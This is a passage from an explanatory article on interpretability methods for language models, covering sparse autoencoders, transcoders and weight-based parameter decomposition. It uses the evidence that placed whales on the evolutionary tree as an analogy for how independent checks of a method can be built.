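In the food example, the change in price showed that the direction was wrong. A selectivity test checks for such side effects, or for whether other directions would have the same effect as the chosen one.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses the second approach to study units that are supposed to stop a model from revealing personal information. Random directions sometimes had more effect than the chosen unit. This could be because a random direction pushes the activation to values it never normally takes and disrupts every prediction. The paper adds a control that replaces the chosen unit's direction with those of 20 other units from the same dictionary, at the same tokens and with the same strength. If the other units suppress a phone number just as well, the effect isn't specific to the chosen one.

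A merged unit such as "red square" can also produce a selective effect, so the researcher would still have to check whether a color change affects squares and circles in the same way.

Another test is to predict a unit's effect on text unlike the dictionary's training data. The "restaurant prices" unit works only when food and price keep the same proportion. On recipes, which mention food without prices, removing the unit would leave some of the food signal behind and create a negative price signal, while removing an accurate food unit would do neither.

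Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did part of such a test for the differences between matched prompts. They repeated their measurements with activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The average exponent stayed above 2 in all three, so the network favors those directions in very different contexts. The check didn't cover the SAE units, and it doesn't show that a direction has the same effect on the model's output in every context.

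### Dictionaries trained on the computation

All of these tests come after the SAE is trained, when it has already divided up the activations. Another approach is to include the network's computation in the SAE's training.

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the network's output. Its loss compares the network's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that such SAEs preserved the model's performance with fewer active units than ordinary SAEs needed.

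This training doesn't reward a dictionary for describing variation that later layers ignore. But it can't determine whether "red" and "square" should be separate features or one merged feature, because both dictionaries leave the network's predictions unchanged. The sparsity prior then determines which one is learned, as in an ordinary SAE.

A transcoder imitates one step of the computation. It takes the input to an MLP, turns it into a sparse code, and uses the code to predict the MLP's output. To change a unit, researchers add its effect to the real MLP's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) writes this addition as

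Δ = D(z′ − z)

where z is the original code, z′ is the edited one, and D contains the decoder directions.

Researchers connect transcoders from different layers into attribution graphs. In the graph for one prompt, each active unit is a node, and each arrow shows how much a unit contributed to another unit or to the predicted word. With the weak connections removed, the graph might show a "food" unit and a "price" unit both pointing to "menu".

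Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that such a graph shows how strongly one node influenced another, but not the rule that connects them. The arrows could look the same whether the "menu" score rises with food and price separately or only when both are present. The graph also can't compute the network's output. It is built from the units the transcoder has learned, so a merged unit becomes a single node.

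### Many transcoder units are neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder units with the neurons of the MLP they imitate. Each neuron in an MLP reads from one set of directions and writes along another. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many units closely matched a single neuron in both its read and write directions. These units were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half of all unit activity in the later layers.

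The researchers then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input, because two functions can give similar outputs on ordinary text and still respond differently to such changes. They calculated each function's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output number changes with each input number. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. The units that matched neurons reached the same 0.3 alone, while all the other units together reached about 0.05.

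The units that matched neurons were also more likely to reappear when the researchers trained another transcoder from a different seed:

| Units in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of repeatable units. The million-unit dictionary had 22,000 of them, close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons when each neuron is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activity.

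This is strong evidence that some transcoder units correspond to steps in the MLP's computation. Experiments on arithmetic also support this conclusion, since removing the contributions of certain neuron-like units in a Llama model reduced its accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The Jacobian result is weaker evidence against the other units, because it covers only small changes and later layers may not read neurons individually. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", for example, three neurons were active, each with several roles. Some transcoder units combined two to four neurons into a clearer signal for "red". Transcoders also had units for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these extra features.

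The starting weights also affected how many units resembled neurons. When training started from neuron directions, 92% of units had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron's input direction, compared with 11% when it started from ordinary random weights. Both transcoders reached the same loss, so loss is not a basis for choosing between them.

### How biologists placed the whales

Transcoders use more of the network's computation than ordinary SAEs do, but they are also trained to keep few units active. If a transcoder and an SAE both contain a "red square" feature, that shared training pressure could be the reason. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that isn't open to the same error. Biologists found such evidence when they were classifying whales.

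For much of the late twentieth century, many paleontologists thought that whales' closest relatives were mesonychians, extinct hoofed meat-eaters with similar teeth. Proteins and DNA sequences suggested that whales belong among the even-toed mammals, which include pigs, camels, deer and hippos. If so, the traditional group of even-toed mammals, like reptiles without birds, leaves out some descendants of its members' common ancestor.

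Either kind of evidence could be wrong. Similar diets can produce similar teeth in unrelated animals. DNA sequences can mislead because each position has only four possible letters, so two fast-changing lineages can easily arrive at the same letter. Felsenstein described this problem, and longer sequences don't necessarily solve it.

Inserted DNA elements are much less likely to have this problem. These short pieces of DNA copy themselves, and the copies land elsewhere in the genome. Two lineages could independently gain the same element at the same place, but this rarely happens because there are so many possible places. Elements also rarely disappear without a trace, and biologists know which state came first because the site was empty before the insertion. A shared insertion is therefore very good evidence of what Hennig wanted, a novelty inherited from a common ancestor.

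In 1997, Norihiro Okada's team in Japan reported insertions that whales share with hippos and ruminants (such as cattle and deer) but not with pigs or camels. In 1999, the team reported others that supported hippos as whales' closest living relatives.

Insertions can also mislead, though for reasons unrelated to diet or to how fast a sequence changes. If only some members of an ancestral species have an insertion, the species descended from it may inherit the insertion in a pattern that doesn't match the order in which they split. This error is less likely when several insertions support the same tree.

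Fossils then provided a third kind of evidence. In 2001, two teams described ankle bones from early whales that still had hind legs. One of the bones had a pulley-shaped surface at both ends, as it does in even-toed mammals. But one team's analysis still placed whales beside the other even-toed mammals instead of among them, so the fossils supported the general relationship better than the whales' exact position.

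The agreement was convincing because the methods' errors would have needed different causes. Suppose two methods each give a certain wrong answer one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both methods give that answer one time in 100. If the same problem causes both errors, both methods give it one time in ten, and the second method adds no evidence.

### Taking the weights apart

Chughtai and Bushnaq had suggested starting from the network's weights, and parameter decomposition does so. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

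W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how much of the direction v is in the incoming activation and outputs that amount of the direction u. The method requires that the components add up to the original weights and that only a few are necessary for any one input. Researchers must also be able to remove the unnecessary ones, or leave them partly or fully on, without changing the output.

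This last requirement can separate "red" from "square". Suppose a matrix reads color and shape separately and passes both on unchanged. For a red square, it should write 1 unit of red and 1 of square. A "red square" component could do this alone by averaging the amounts of red and square and writing the result, (1 + 1)/2 = 1, to both. But a "red circle" component would read (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 on the same object. Leaving it on would change the output to 1.5 units of red, 1 of square and 0.5 of circle. Separate components for blue and circle would both read zero on a red square, so leaving them on wouldn't change the output. The requirement therefore rules out the merged components, even though fewer of them need to be active.

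If the network instead had a neuron that activated only when red and square occurred together, a component that read both would be correct, and the method could keep it. Parameter decomposition can therefore distinguish two networks that an SAE could not tell apart.

Researchers developed the method in three stages. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) used components as large as the whole network and estimated which ones mattered for each input. This took too much memory for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used the smaller components in the formula and tested random combinations of partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

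They used VPD on all 24 weight matrices inside the four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 components in use, around 205 of them necessary for a typical token. They also compared VPD with transcoders for the same model:

- **Size:** When the researchers allowed VPD eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in step with dictionary size.
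- **Readability:** VPD components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder units and better than end-to-end ones on a test in which a language model had to spot an example that didn't belong.
- **Accuracy:** VPD preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders for the same goal, though the transcoders then did worse on goals they hadn't been trained for.

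The first result matters most because it suggests that VPD doesn't keep dividing components just because it has room for more. But even if the number of components is stable, they could still be the wrong ones.

VPD also doesn't fully meet its own requirement. The search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, where zero means no change. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance isn't desirable, because the search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice, but they want more resistance than VPD has now. With only the components VPD marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its original training.

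### What weight-based methods share with SAEs

Parameter decomposition avoids some of an SAE's assumptions. It doesn't treat an activation as a sum of features, and its components keep to the original network's architecture. But like an SAE, it is designed to find explanations with few active parts, and its results depend on the texts used in training.

Parameter decomposition can still merge variables that always occur together. Suppose a matrix reads food and price separately, but every activation contains them in the proportion 3 to 4. A single component could read the direction (0.6, 0.8) and write everything the matrix would write for it. The leftover weights would produce zero on every activation in the data, so no combination of removals could reveal the mistake. Like an SAE, parameter decomposition would find "restaurant prices" until someone added texts in which food and price vary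 separately.

Larger models present a more immediate problem. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with transcoders and with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. They scored readability with a test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.20. To measure selectivity, they chose a unit from a separate SAE and removed the weight components that affected it most. They divided the change in that unit by the change in the other units, and compared the result with removing random components, which would score 1. These are the results for the two larger models:

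| Method | Readability, Gemma-2-2B | Readability, Qwen3-8B | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. On GPT-2 Small, its readability was 0.37, compared with 0.68 for ASPD. The selectivity test may be unfair to VPD because it takes SAE units as the correct targets, and a method that divided the activations differently could score badly even if it was right, but that doesn't explain the poor readability. Cao and colleagues decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole network together, so VPD might do better in its original form.

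ASPD works on larger models partly because it uses an SAE. It learns a sparse code for the activations and uses the same code to determine which weight components are on. In GPT-2 Small, it found components for several known steps in the Mary-and-John task. Removing one pair largely suppressed the attention pattern that Cao and colleagues expected it to control, which is good evidence that the components do something specific. But a match between ASPD and an ordinary SAE would add little, for the same reason as a match between a transcoder and an SAE.

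Weight-based methods therefore can't yet provide the independent check on dictionaries that inserted DNA provided on the classification of whales. VPD is less likely to fail in the same ways as an SAE, but so far it has worked well only on small networks. ASPD works on larger ones but shares the SAE's sparse code. A good first test would be to train ordinary SAEs on Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, pick out units that look like combinations, such as "red square", and check whether VPD separates their parts.
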